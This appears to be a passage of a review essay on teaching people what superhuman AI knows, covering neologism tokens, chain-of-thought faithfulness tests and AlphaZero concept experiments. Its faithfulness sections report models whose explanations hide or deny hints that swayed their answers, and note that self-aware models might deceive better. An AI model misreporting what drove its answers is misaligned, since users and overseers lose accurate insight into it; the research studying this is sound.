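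The strength of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cites a finding by Gröger and colleagues that a model's size alone can inflate similarity scores. After they corrected for this, the trend in overall similarity largely disappeared, though better models still agreed more on which items are close neighbours. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost the opposite pattern among language models, which agreed strongly on the broad layout but less on neighbours. Models may also share a representation but use it differently. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment by Usama and Chang in which the similarity between models was 0.875 just before the models committed to an answer and 0.274 afterwards.

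Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen. They argue that it seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but that a superhuman machine can by definition do things people don't know how to do. Both sides may be right, but about different concepts. The convergence studies mostly compare models with one another on familiar material such as captions and ordinary sentences, so they are better evidence about concepts like dogs and wolves than about ideas no human has had. For example, two chess programs could represent an idea in the same way even if no human player understands it.

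### Coining a word for a machine's concept

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose new words for such ideas. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a token with a starting embedding, such as that of an existing word. They then write instructions that contain the token, and pair each with one response that shows the concept and one that does not. Training adjusts only the new token's embedding, to make the first response more likely relative to the second. The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the token is absent.

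One of the new tokens stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, an ordinary Gemma model strongly favoured 5 and 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Adding the token to the request made the guesses much more varied and sharply raised that chance.

That token conveyed a human concept to the model, but teaching humans requires conveying the model's concepts to them. To try this, the researchers had Gemma score its own responses, then trained a token they called "good" with a small *m* for "machine" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the token to ask for an extremely good tiramisu recipe, the response was effusive. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, the model refused to give a recipe, citing safety. On average, Gemma scored the first kind of response 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2.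 The difference is modest, but someone who tries the word can discover that the model rates refusals poorly.

In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) used a questionnaire to ask a model what its new words meant. A second model compiled the answers into a description of each word, and the researchers tested each description by putting it into the request in place of the word. Across seven simple concepts, the words closed on average 92% of the gap between the model's usual responses and the training examples, and the descriptions closed 83%.

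Some of the model's one-word synonyms, which the researchers call "machine-only synonyms", worked for no reason a person could see. For a token trained on single-sentence answers, the model generated "lack". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened the responses of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A description can therefore pass the test without informing a person, and it can also mislead them. The researchers trained one token on deliberately incorrect answers. Its description had an even stronger effect than the token itself, but it called for random words, strings of characters and misspellings. Following that description will make a model give wrong answers, but a person who reads it will think the token means gibberish.

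A new word lets people refer to a concept before they understand it, much as doctors can name a syndrome before they know its cause. The most demanding token in the follow-up stood for responses to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. Requests with the token succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts that used five examples instead. A user could ask for this property fairly reliably without knowing what it consists of. Later work such as *Concept Tokens* (2026) and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also uses new tokens to influence models, so it remains largely untested whether people can learn a machine's concept from its word.

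### Learning the concept in conversation

A language model could also explain its words. Kim and colleagues call their version of this "agentic interpretability". The model adapts to the user and takes the initiative in the conversation, and the user builds up a picture of how the model works. Kim and colleagues imagine a chess model that introduces an idea called "super_chess_37" to a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The model sets puzzles suited to the player, and the player asks questions.

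To find out whether the player has learned the idea, researchers could show her new positions and compare her judgement of whether it applies with the model's. This could expose a human simulator. If the model had explained the idea in familiar terms that it does not use, her judgements would differ from the model's in positions where those terms and the model's idea give different answers. But researchers need a way to determine the model's judgement without relying on its explanations. A computer can calculate it from a concept vector, a direction in a network's internal activity that stands for one concept. Nobody has such a measurement for whether the diamond is really in the vault. Where none exists, Kim and colleagues would use results instead, such as whether the player's rating improves. An improvement shows that she has learned something useful, but not that it was the model's idea.

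They also warn that models often do not know why they behave as they do, just as native speakers often cannot explain their own grammar. One suggestion is "open-model surgery", in which researchers alter a model's internal activity while it explains what is changing, much as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during an operation. Made-up explanations would be harder to sustain because they would have to fit the effects of changes the researchers chose.

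### What a lesson can leave out

Two omissions can cause the same average error but different amounts of damage. Suppose an AI values houses at €3,000 per square metre, adds or subtracts €600 depending on the garden, and subtracts €30,000 for the one house in fifty on the flood plain. A learner who never hears about gardens is wrong by €600 on every house. A learner who never hears about the flood plain is also wrong by €600 on average, but the error is €30,000 on each house it affects, which is large enough to ruin a buyer's decision. A learner who trusts the teacher will also infer, as the electrician's apprentice did, that whatever the teacher left out doesn't matter.

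Leaving something out of a lesson is unfaithful if the teacher gives no warning and knows the learner will apply the lesson to cases where the missing part changes the decision. In a lesson on valuing houses, adding "except on the flood plain" is enough of a warning, even if the learner never finds out how to value the houses there.

In an experiment reported in *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025) had 288 people predict house prices with a model's help. They varied how complex the model's decision rules were and whether participants could see them. Transparent models, especially sparse ones, helped people learn *from* the AI, so that they later made better predictions on their own. Opaque models and more complex transparent ones mainly helped people learn *about* the AI, so that they became less likely to dismiss its advice when they should have used it.

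When people made decisions with the AI, the best design depended on their ability. Less able participants did best with transparent models of moderate complexity. The most able did best with opaque models, because they had less to learn from the model and were more likely to wrongly discount its advice. An employer who wants good joint decisions might therefore choose a different model from a teacher who wants capable pupils.

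The sparse models in this experiment were simple, so people who saw the rule saw how the model worked. A short rule from a far more capable AI would only be a summary, and could miss exceptions like the flood plain. People who see a rule may still not notice where it fails. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people who saw the workings of a simple model predicted its output better, but seeing a model's workings made people worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Feedback may help more. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) points out that people who learn the correct answer after each case can better judge both their own accuracy and the AI's. A valuer who had learned only the price per square metre would find out about the flood plain from the first sale there.

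## Whether an AI's explanation reflects what it knows

A valuer can check her rule against sale prices to find where it fails, but this won't tell her whether the AI uses that rule itself. The AI might judge houses by the wording of the estate agent's advertisement and talk about floor area and gardens because human valuers do. Researchers have several ways to test for this.

### The process and the knowledge

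An explanation can be faithful to the process that produced an answer or to the knowledge that justifies it. A mathematician who finds a theorem by trying examples, guessing and abandoning two wrong proofs will usually lecture only on the proof that worked. Her lecture leaves out most of how she found the theorem, but it presents her actual reasons for believing it, and students can learn the theorem from it. An AI's written proof can do the same, though it may not match the version that a computer checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs.

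Students usually need to learn what an AI knows more than how it came to know it. But a student who wants to find theorems herself should also hear about the guesses and dead ends, and anyone who has to predict what an AI will do next needs to know what actually drives its answers.

How an AI reaches its answers also matters when learners can't check its explanation for themselves. Suppose an AI correctly classifies 95% of lung scans and explains that tumours have ragged edges. If it relies on the edges, its accuracy is evidence that ragged edges indicate cancer. But if it relies on a mark that the cancer ward's scanner leaves on every image, its accuracy is no evidence about edges, even if the explanation happens to be true. Doctors could check this explanation in a textbook, but nobody can look up knowledge that only the AI has. The AI's accuracy may then be the main reason to believe its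 explanation, and it supports the explanation only if the explanation describes how the AI reaches its answers.

### Planting a hint

One way to test whether an explanation reflects how a model reached its answer is to plant an influence and see whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with and without such an influence. Sometimes they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). In other cases they added a remark that the user thought a particular answer was right. When the influence pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy across 13 tasks fell by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported these wrong answers, and only one mentioned the influence.

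Claude normally judged the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" plausible, because shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. After seeing examples whose correct answer was always (A), it wrote that "eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf, and chose "(A) implausible".

Some of the unfaithful explanations were mostly sound. In another question, Claude had to decide whether someone following a list of steps and turns would return to the starting point. It correctly calculated that they would. After a user suggested the other answer, Claude repeated the calculation correctly but added that the person was "not where we started" because they now faced a different way. A pupil could learn to track positions from either explanation. The second omitted only that the user's suggestion had decided how Claude read the question.

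Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, also often fail to mention hints that influenced their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Young ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and had another AI judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. Young also ran a keyword search for mentions of the hint in the final answer, which is the part users normally read.

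| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint (AI judge) | Final answer mentions the hint (keywords) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 29.8% |

The keyword search is the cruder method, which is probably why Qwen's second figure is higher than its first. Averaged over all 12 models, it found hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. A learner who sees only the final answer may therefore miss the most important part of the explanation, even when the model included it in its reasoning.

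How often models acknowledge hints depends heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1's rate was almost twice as high in Young's study as in the Anthropic researchers' study, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a more lenient judge. Within Young's data, a second way of judging raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The kind of hint also matters, since models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those that told the model it had chosen the same answer before. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Unreported helpful hints are more worrying for teaching, because the explanation makes it look as if the model worked out something it had been given.

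A model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint it was given, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider an option and find good reasons for it, and those reasons would then be part of how it reached its answer. Denying the hint is harder to excuse. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models wrote that they saw no hints in the question while using one. Even a model that disclosed every planted hint might leave out other influences that nobody thought to test.

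### Altering the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue, and counted how often the final answer changed. In one problem, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. Changing the 24% to 20% in its reasoning affected its answer. The model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

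The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The researchers also checked whether the text helped in some hidden way. Replacing it with rows of dots, which gave the model the same extra computation, did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning. Rewording it hardly changed accuracy, so the model probably did not encode extra information in the exact phrasing.

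If a model's answer stays the same whatever the steps are, the steps do not describe how it reached the answer. They can still be a good lesson. A model that can add 264 and 964 immediately may also write out correct steps, and a child can learn addition from those. The test can also wrongly suggest that a model ignored its reasoning, because a model that notices the planted mistake and corrects it will give the same answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning and compare it with the text.

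*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) reduces this uncertainty with a task in which every correct step is known. Four boxes contain the letters A, B, C and D, and the model writes down the arrangement after each swap. Suppose the model correctly writes A, B, C, D, and Xin changes that line to B, A, C, D. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 2 and 3, the correct result is A, C, B, D, but a model that relies on the altered line will write B, C, A, D. What the model writes next therefore shows whether it followed the change, returned to the correct sequence or made another mistake. Models returned to the correct sequence in at most 6% of cases. They also needed the written steps on problems with four or more swaps, where even the best models did no better than chance without them.

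### Predicting the model from its explanation

A learner's expectations are a more direct test of teaching. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, had people read a model's answer and explanation and then predict its answers to related questions, known as counterfactuals. Their measure, counterfactual simulatability, has two parts. If C\* is the set of related questions to which the explanation implies an answer, then

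precision = (questions in C\* where the person's prediction matches the model's answer) / (all questions in C\*)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two questions in C\*)

Suppose a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. This implies "yes" to "Can penguins fly?", "Can ostriches fly?" and "Could a robin reach a rooftop?" If the model answers "no", "no" and "yes", only one of the three matches, so the explanation's precision is 1/3.

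One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of content words they share by the number of distinct content words in the pair. The penguin and ostrich questions share one of three words, and the robin question shares none with either. The average similarity is (1/3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/9, so generality is 8/9. If the model had written only that all eagles can fly, a reader could have predicted its answers about golden eagles and bald eagles. Precision would be 1, assuming the model answers "yes" to both, but generality would fall to 1/2 because those two questions share two of four words.

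Low precision means that an explanation often leads the learner to expect answers the model doesn't give. In one case from the experiment, GPT-4 answered that a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. But when the researchers asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it answered "no". On such yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, and GPT-3.5's about 77%.

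How convincing people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated with its precision (about 0.02 at most), although raters agreed moderately well with each other about which explanations were convincing (a correlation of about 0.38). Training that rewards convincing explanations may therefore do little for faithfulness. For open-ended tasks such as summarising, where many answers are acceptable, *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) instead counts how often the model's output is among those a reader would expect.

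Precision alone does not show how much the explanation contributed, because people might have guessed the model's answers anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the improvement. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A predictor then sees a similar patient, who differs in one or two respects such as age, and predicts the model's answer with and without the explanation. The score is

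(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they gain 9 of the 30 points available, so the score is 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider would miss.

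The predictors were language models, so this is only indirect evidence that explanations help people. However, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human predictors about as well as the humans agreed with each other, which makes it reasonable to substitute models for people on simple questions.

Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. But in two tasks that Mayne and colleagues examined more closely, misleading explanations had more to do with factors like education and occupation than with sex or race. They conclude that the models were mostly struggling to put complicated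 judgements into words rather than hiding a bias.

### Whether faithfulness improves with capability

A wider capability gap would be less of a problem if more capable models explained themselves more faithfully. Results are mixed on whether they do, partly because the tests measure different things. Size here means the number of parameters, most of which are the network's weights. The table also includes a test from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), in which models had to edit a text so that their own answer about it would change.

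| Test | Result as models get larger |
|---|---|
| Does the answer change when the model reasons in writing? (Lanham and colleagues) | On seven of eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often than the 13-billion one. |
| Does the model follow an altered step? (Xin) | In one family, Qwen3, the rate rose from 16–18% at 0.6 billion parameters to 97–100% at 14 billion. |
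| Does the reasoning acknowledge a hint? (Young) | There was no clear trend: size explained about 7% of the variation between models. |
| Do explanations help predict the model? (Mayne and colleagues) | Scores rose with size in two families of open models, but showed no clear trend among proprietary ones. |
| Does the model's edit change its own answer? (*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*) | Each doubling in size went with a gain of 12 percentage points. |

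Much of the improvement in larger models is due to very small models explaining themselves badly. A model that can't keep track of four boxes can't follow an altered arrangement either, and Xin found a correlation of 0.99 between following the change and getting the steps right. Larger models still followed changes more often when Xin counted only problems whose earlier steps the model had got right. Mayne and colleagues suspect that the link with size disappears above a modest level of ability.

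The opposite trends in the two reasoning tests can both be right. A model relies on its written steps when it can't do the task without them, and a more capable model can do more without them. This change begins to appear in Xin's data. On problems with only two swaps, the smallest Qwen3 model with full training answered correctly without any steps 9% of the time, and the largest did so 58% of the time. If larger models can also solve longer problems without written steps, the steps they do write may become a presentation for the reader, as in the mathematician's lecture. They could still teach well, but they would no longer be evidence of how the model reached its answer.

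None of these tests covers knowledge that people lack. The researchers could always work out the right answer, count the swaps or wait for the model's next reply.

### Training a model to describe itself

If researchers can find out what happens inside a model without relying on the model's own account, they can train it to report what they found. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using three kinds of ground truth, or independent evidence of the correct description.

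One task was to describe what a direction in the model's internal activity stands for. If a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The researchers trained the model on descriptions from an automated procedure, then had it describe directions it had not seen. An AI judge gave its descriptions 76 out of 100, compared with 40 for an untrained model. The other two tasks were to predict the exact effects of changes the researchers made. In one, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether and how the answer changed. In the other, they added a hint to a multiple-choice question and recorded whether and how the answer changed when they removed the hint.

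| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Replacing internal activity | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

So the ability was largely absent before training, and a model learned to describe itself better than another model learned to describe it. But when the task was to label directions inside Llama-3.1-8B, the judge scored two sibling models as highly as Llama-3.1-8B itself, and a much larger model from the same family somewhat lower. Li and colleagues think the advantage comes from having internal activity similar to that of the model being described.

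Other researchers use the model's behaviour as the ground truth. Li and colleagues mention earlier work by Binder, Plunkett and others on whether models can describe patterns in their own outputs. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a method by Hase and Potts that rewards reasoning that lets a simulator predict what the model will do on altered inputs.

All of this training depends on the quality of its ground truth. The labels for internal directions are in ordinary words, so for a concept that no human has, the procedure would presumably pick the nearest familiar description, and the model would learn to repeat it. The labels contained errors even for familiar concepts, and the trained model's descriptions were slightly better than the official labels at predicting when a direction would be active.

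Li and colleagues also suggest training in the opposite direction, so that a model's behaviour matches its explanations. This would make the explanations faithful, but the model might lose the knowledge that was worth teaching. A chess program trained to play only moves it could explain might well play worse. The researchers also warn that a model that understands itself better could deceive people better, and they would always check important self-descriptions by other means.

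### Experts who cannot say what they know

People also have difficulty explaining what they know. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and Turpin and colleagues point out that people often give inaccurate accounts of their own thinking. An outsider who watches an expert at work may therefore describe the skill better than the expert can.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this with maths tutors. They used real tutoring conversations with children in the first to fifth grades, each ending in a mistake, such as giving 99 as the value of 6 × 9 + 2. Each mistake was paired with one reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert. The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and asked it to list the steps in the experts' thinking. For comparison,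 they used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

People with no experience of tutoring maths then read one of the guides, studied three examples and replied to five new mistakes. After exclusions, 456 people remained in five groups. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was, and the researchers compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

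| Guidance | How far novices scored below experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without seeing conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide from conversations, any number of steps | −0.09 |

Novices using the guide GPT-4o wrote after seeing the experts' replies scored about as well as the experts, and the gap between the two groups was 0.517 points smaller than with the interview guide. GPT-4o needed those replies, since the guide it wrote from general knowledge alone was no better than the interview guide.

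Most of the advantage of GPT-4o's guide came from tone. The gap in caring was 0.818 points smaller than with the experts' guide, while the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's guide had separate steps for acknowledging the child's effort and for ending with encouragement, whereas the experts' guide listed encouragement as one of many options. The experts may have thought encouragement too obvious to emphasise, or may not have noticed how often they gave it.

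GPT-4o both wrote the winning guide and scored the replies, so the guide may partly have taught novices to write replies that GPT-4o scores highly. Experienced tutors rated 40 replies to check the scoring, but nobody measured whether the children would have learned more. The experiment shows that the guide was useful, but not that it was faithful to what the experts know. A suitable test of faithfulness would be counterfactual simulatability, in which novices who had read the guide predict how an expert would reply to a new mistake.

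The tutors could try to describe their own skill, but AlphaZero can't, because it produces only moves and evaluations. Anyone who wants to teach its ideas has to work them out from its games and internal activity.

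## Chess and Go: what people have learned from machines that beat them

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for ideas and used chess positions to try to teach them to four grandmasters. This is the most direct attempt so far to teach people something only a machine knew, but the experiment was very small. Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. Professionals began studying with superhuman programs in about 2017, and records of their games cover millions of moves from before and after.

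### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero looks ahead before it moves. It builds a tree of possible moves and replies, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and ends up with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if an idea lies behind the preferred line, some pattern in the network's activity should be stronger along that line than along the rejected ones. They represent the pattern as a concept vector v and solve

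minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here z⁺ₜ lists the activity of every unit in one layer of the network after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ does the same for a rejected line. The product v·z multiplies v and z entry by entry and adds the results. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small forces most of them to zero, so v involves only a few units. The condition also needs some margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it.

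The layer in which the researchers found many of their concepts has 16,384 units, but suppose it had only three. On the preferred line, their activity is (4, 1, 3) after one move and (5, 2, 4) after two. On the rejected line, it is (4, 3, 1) and then (5, 1, 2). The first unit is equally active on both lines. The second is lower on the preferred line after one move and higher after two. Only the third is higher on the preferred line both times, so with a margin of 1 the smallest vector that works is (0, 0, ½).

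Some plans work by preventing something, and for those the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branch off later, because each extra comparison rules out vectors that fit the earlier ones by chance.

The researchers looked for advanced ideas in positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a version of itself rated 75 points lower on the Elo scale used in chess. They chose layers of the network in which AlphaZero's own games produced more varied activity than grandmasters' games did. In the layer with 16,384 units, for example, describing the activity took 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games.

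### Keeping what is teachable and new

Many of the vectors this search finds are not useful for teaching, because they apply to only one position or represent ideas people already have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had shown that researchers can decode many human chess concepts from the network's activity, even though AlphaZero was not trained on human games.

The first filter tested whether another program could learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where that vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the pupil, choosing the latest one from its training that picked the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. This version could play chess but presumably lacked the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some prototypes,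 then tested it on others.

Pupils learned faster from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes had the same effect as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns of activity typical of grandmasters' games, and again from patterns typical of AlphaZero's games. They kept the vector only if the AlphaZero patterns always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. Together the filters would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

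Neither filter involves a human learner. People might still be unable to learn a concept that one version of AlphaZero can teach another. The novelty score only shows that a pattern is rare in grandmasters' games, which could be because nobody has thought of the idea or because people know it but can't use it successfully in a game.

### A queen for two pieces

One of the surviving concepts appears in a position just before White's ninth move. The grandmaster who tried this puzzle chose 9.Be3, which puts a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5. Black attacks the bishop with the pawn move 9...h6, and the bishop retreats to e3 after all, so White seems to have given Black a free move.

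The purpose of the free move becomes clear after 10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4, which threatens White's queen. White takes the knight with 13.hxg4 and lets Black take the queen (13...Bxd4 14.Bxd4). By the usual count, White has traded nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six. But White is better because the pawn on h6 has weakened the shelter around Black's king, and would be losing if that pawn were still on h7.

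In another position with the same concept, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. Five moves later it sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king to open the position. The grandmaster missed this idea too and, after seeing it, called the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using short-term threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims. They concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common for AlphaZero. A graph relating the concept to known ones links it to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links are far from a definition.

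### Four grandmasters

The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then went through the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or explained the ideas in words.

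| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

For the fourth player, the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gives 44% after the lesson, which would be 7 of 16. The discrepancy hardly affects a simple test of the two overall proportions (calculated here, not in the paper), which gives z ≈ 2.33 with the published counts and 2.25 with the preprint's. If nothing had changed, a difference this large between the proportions would arise about 2% of the time. The test is only a rough guide because it treats all the puzzle results as independent, although they came from just four people.

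Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because no set of scores with these rises and falls could have one below about 0.32. Even at 0.32, the average gain would be 2.7 standard errors above zero. A cruder test that counts only rises and falls gives weaker evidence of improvement, since 10 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time.

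### What the grandmasters may have learned

The grandmasters probably did get better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but it is less certain that they learned the particular concepts. When the researchers taught a program, they compared it with one that had studied random positions, but the human study had no such control group. After a dozen surprising solutions, a player might simply learn to look for odd, quiet moves, which would help with any AlphaZero puzzle. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it less likely with players who already routinely search for unusual ideas.

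The puzzles also differed between the phases. The researchers assigned them at random, so differences in difficulty should not favour either phase on average, but with 12 puzzles each, those differences could easily change one player's score. The player who began with none correct gained the most, as one would expect if that player's first set happened to be hard.

"Correct" meant that the grandmaster chose the same move as AlphaZero, so another strong move would have counted as a mistake. This scoring is useful for judging faithfulness because it measures how well the learner can predict the teacher, much as counterfactual simulatability does for written explanations. But a player can choose AlphaZero's move for a different reason. The new puzzles followed the lesson and came from the same concepts, so the experiment was an unaided test, not a transfer test. It also gives no evidence about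 whether the players kept what they had learned or won more games with it.

Some lessons failed, as when the grandmaster in the preprint's example rejected the move 18.a4. Schut and colleagues suggest that "overthinking," the difficulty of the puzzles, and some concepts being harder to teach may have affected scores.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* argues instead that people often know an idea and notice it on the board, but reject it because they miss a critical move further on. Provoking a weak pawn, as 9.Bg5 does, is a familiar idea, but it is hard to see that a queen sacrifice four moves later makes it worthwhile. On this view, AlphaZero was ahead of the grandmasters because it did more reasoning, not because it had concepts they lacked.

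This may well explain why they missed the moves the first time. It explains their improvement less well, since solving a few puzzles is unlikely to make a grandmaster calculate faster. They could have learned which lines are worth calculating, for example that giving up the queen for two pieces may be worth checking when the enemy king is exposed. Such knowledge would be useful and new to them even though they already knew each idea involved. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar when they attribute the difference between AlphaZero and people partly to which ideas each treats as relevant in a given position.

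Schut and colleagues call the result a "proof of concept". Follow-up work has examined other networks, but no one seems to have repeated the experiment with human learners. In 2025, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, adapted the concept vectors to a network that plays at grandmaster level without looking ahead. They tested how accurately they could detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the network's activity. Accuracy reached 85% in early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% in deep ones. It also fell when the pieces began the game in a shuffled order. Vectors learned from ordinary chess recognised a knight outpost (a secure advanced square for a knight) 84% of the time in ordinary positions and 72% in shuffled ones.

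Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become more alien closer to the choice of move. If so, the late layers are a good place to look for ideas that people lack, though they are unlikely to contain ready-made human explanations. But a simple vector can miss a concept that the network represents in a more complicated way, so low accuracy doesn't prove that the concept is gone.

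### What professional Go players picked up

By one estimate, the gap between people and machines is even clearer in Go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has exceeded a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. A player rated 3,900 would expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it. Professionals nonetheless began to play better soon after such programs appeared.

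*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the quality of 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021, considering only the first 60 moves of each game. In every position, the superhuman program KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the professional's 52%, the professional's move scores 100 − 3 = 97. The average score changed little for the first 66 years and rose markedly after 2016–17.

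According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern. Move quality was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in under two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

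Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen before. These novel moves used to score 0.61 points lower on average than other moves. After 2016–17, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to about 0.10 points.

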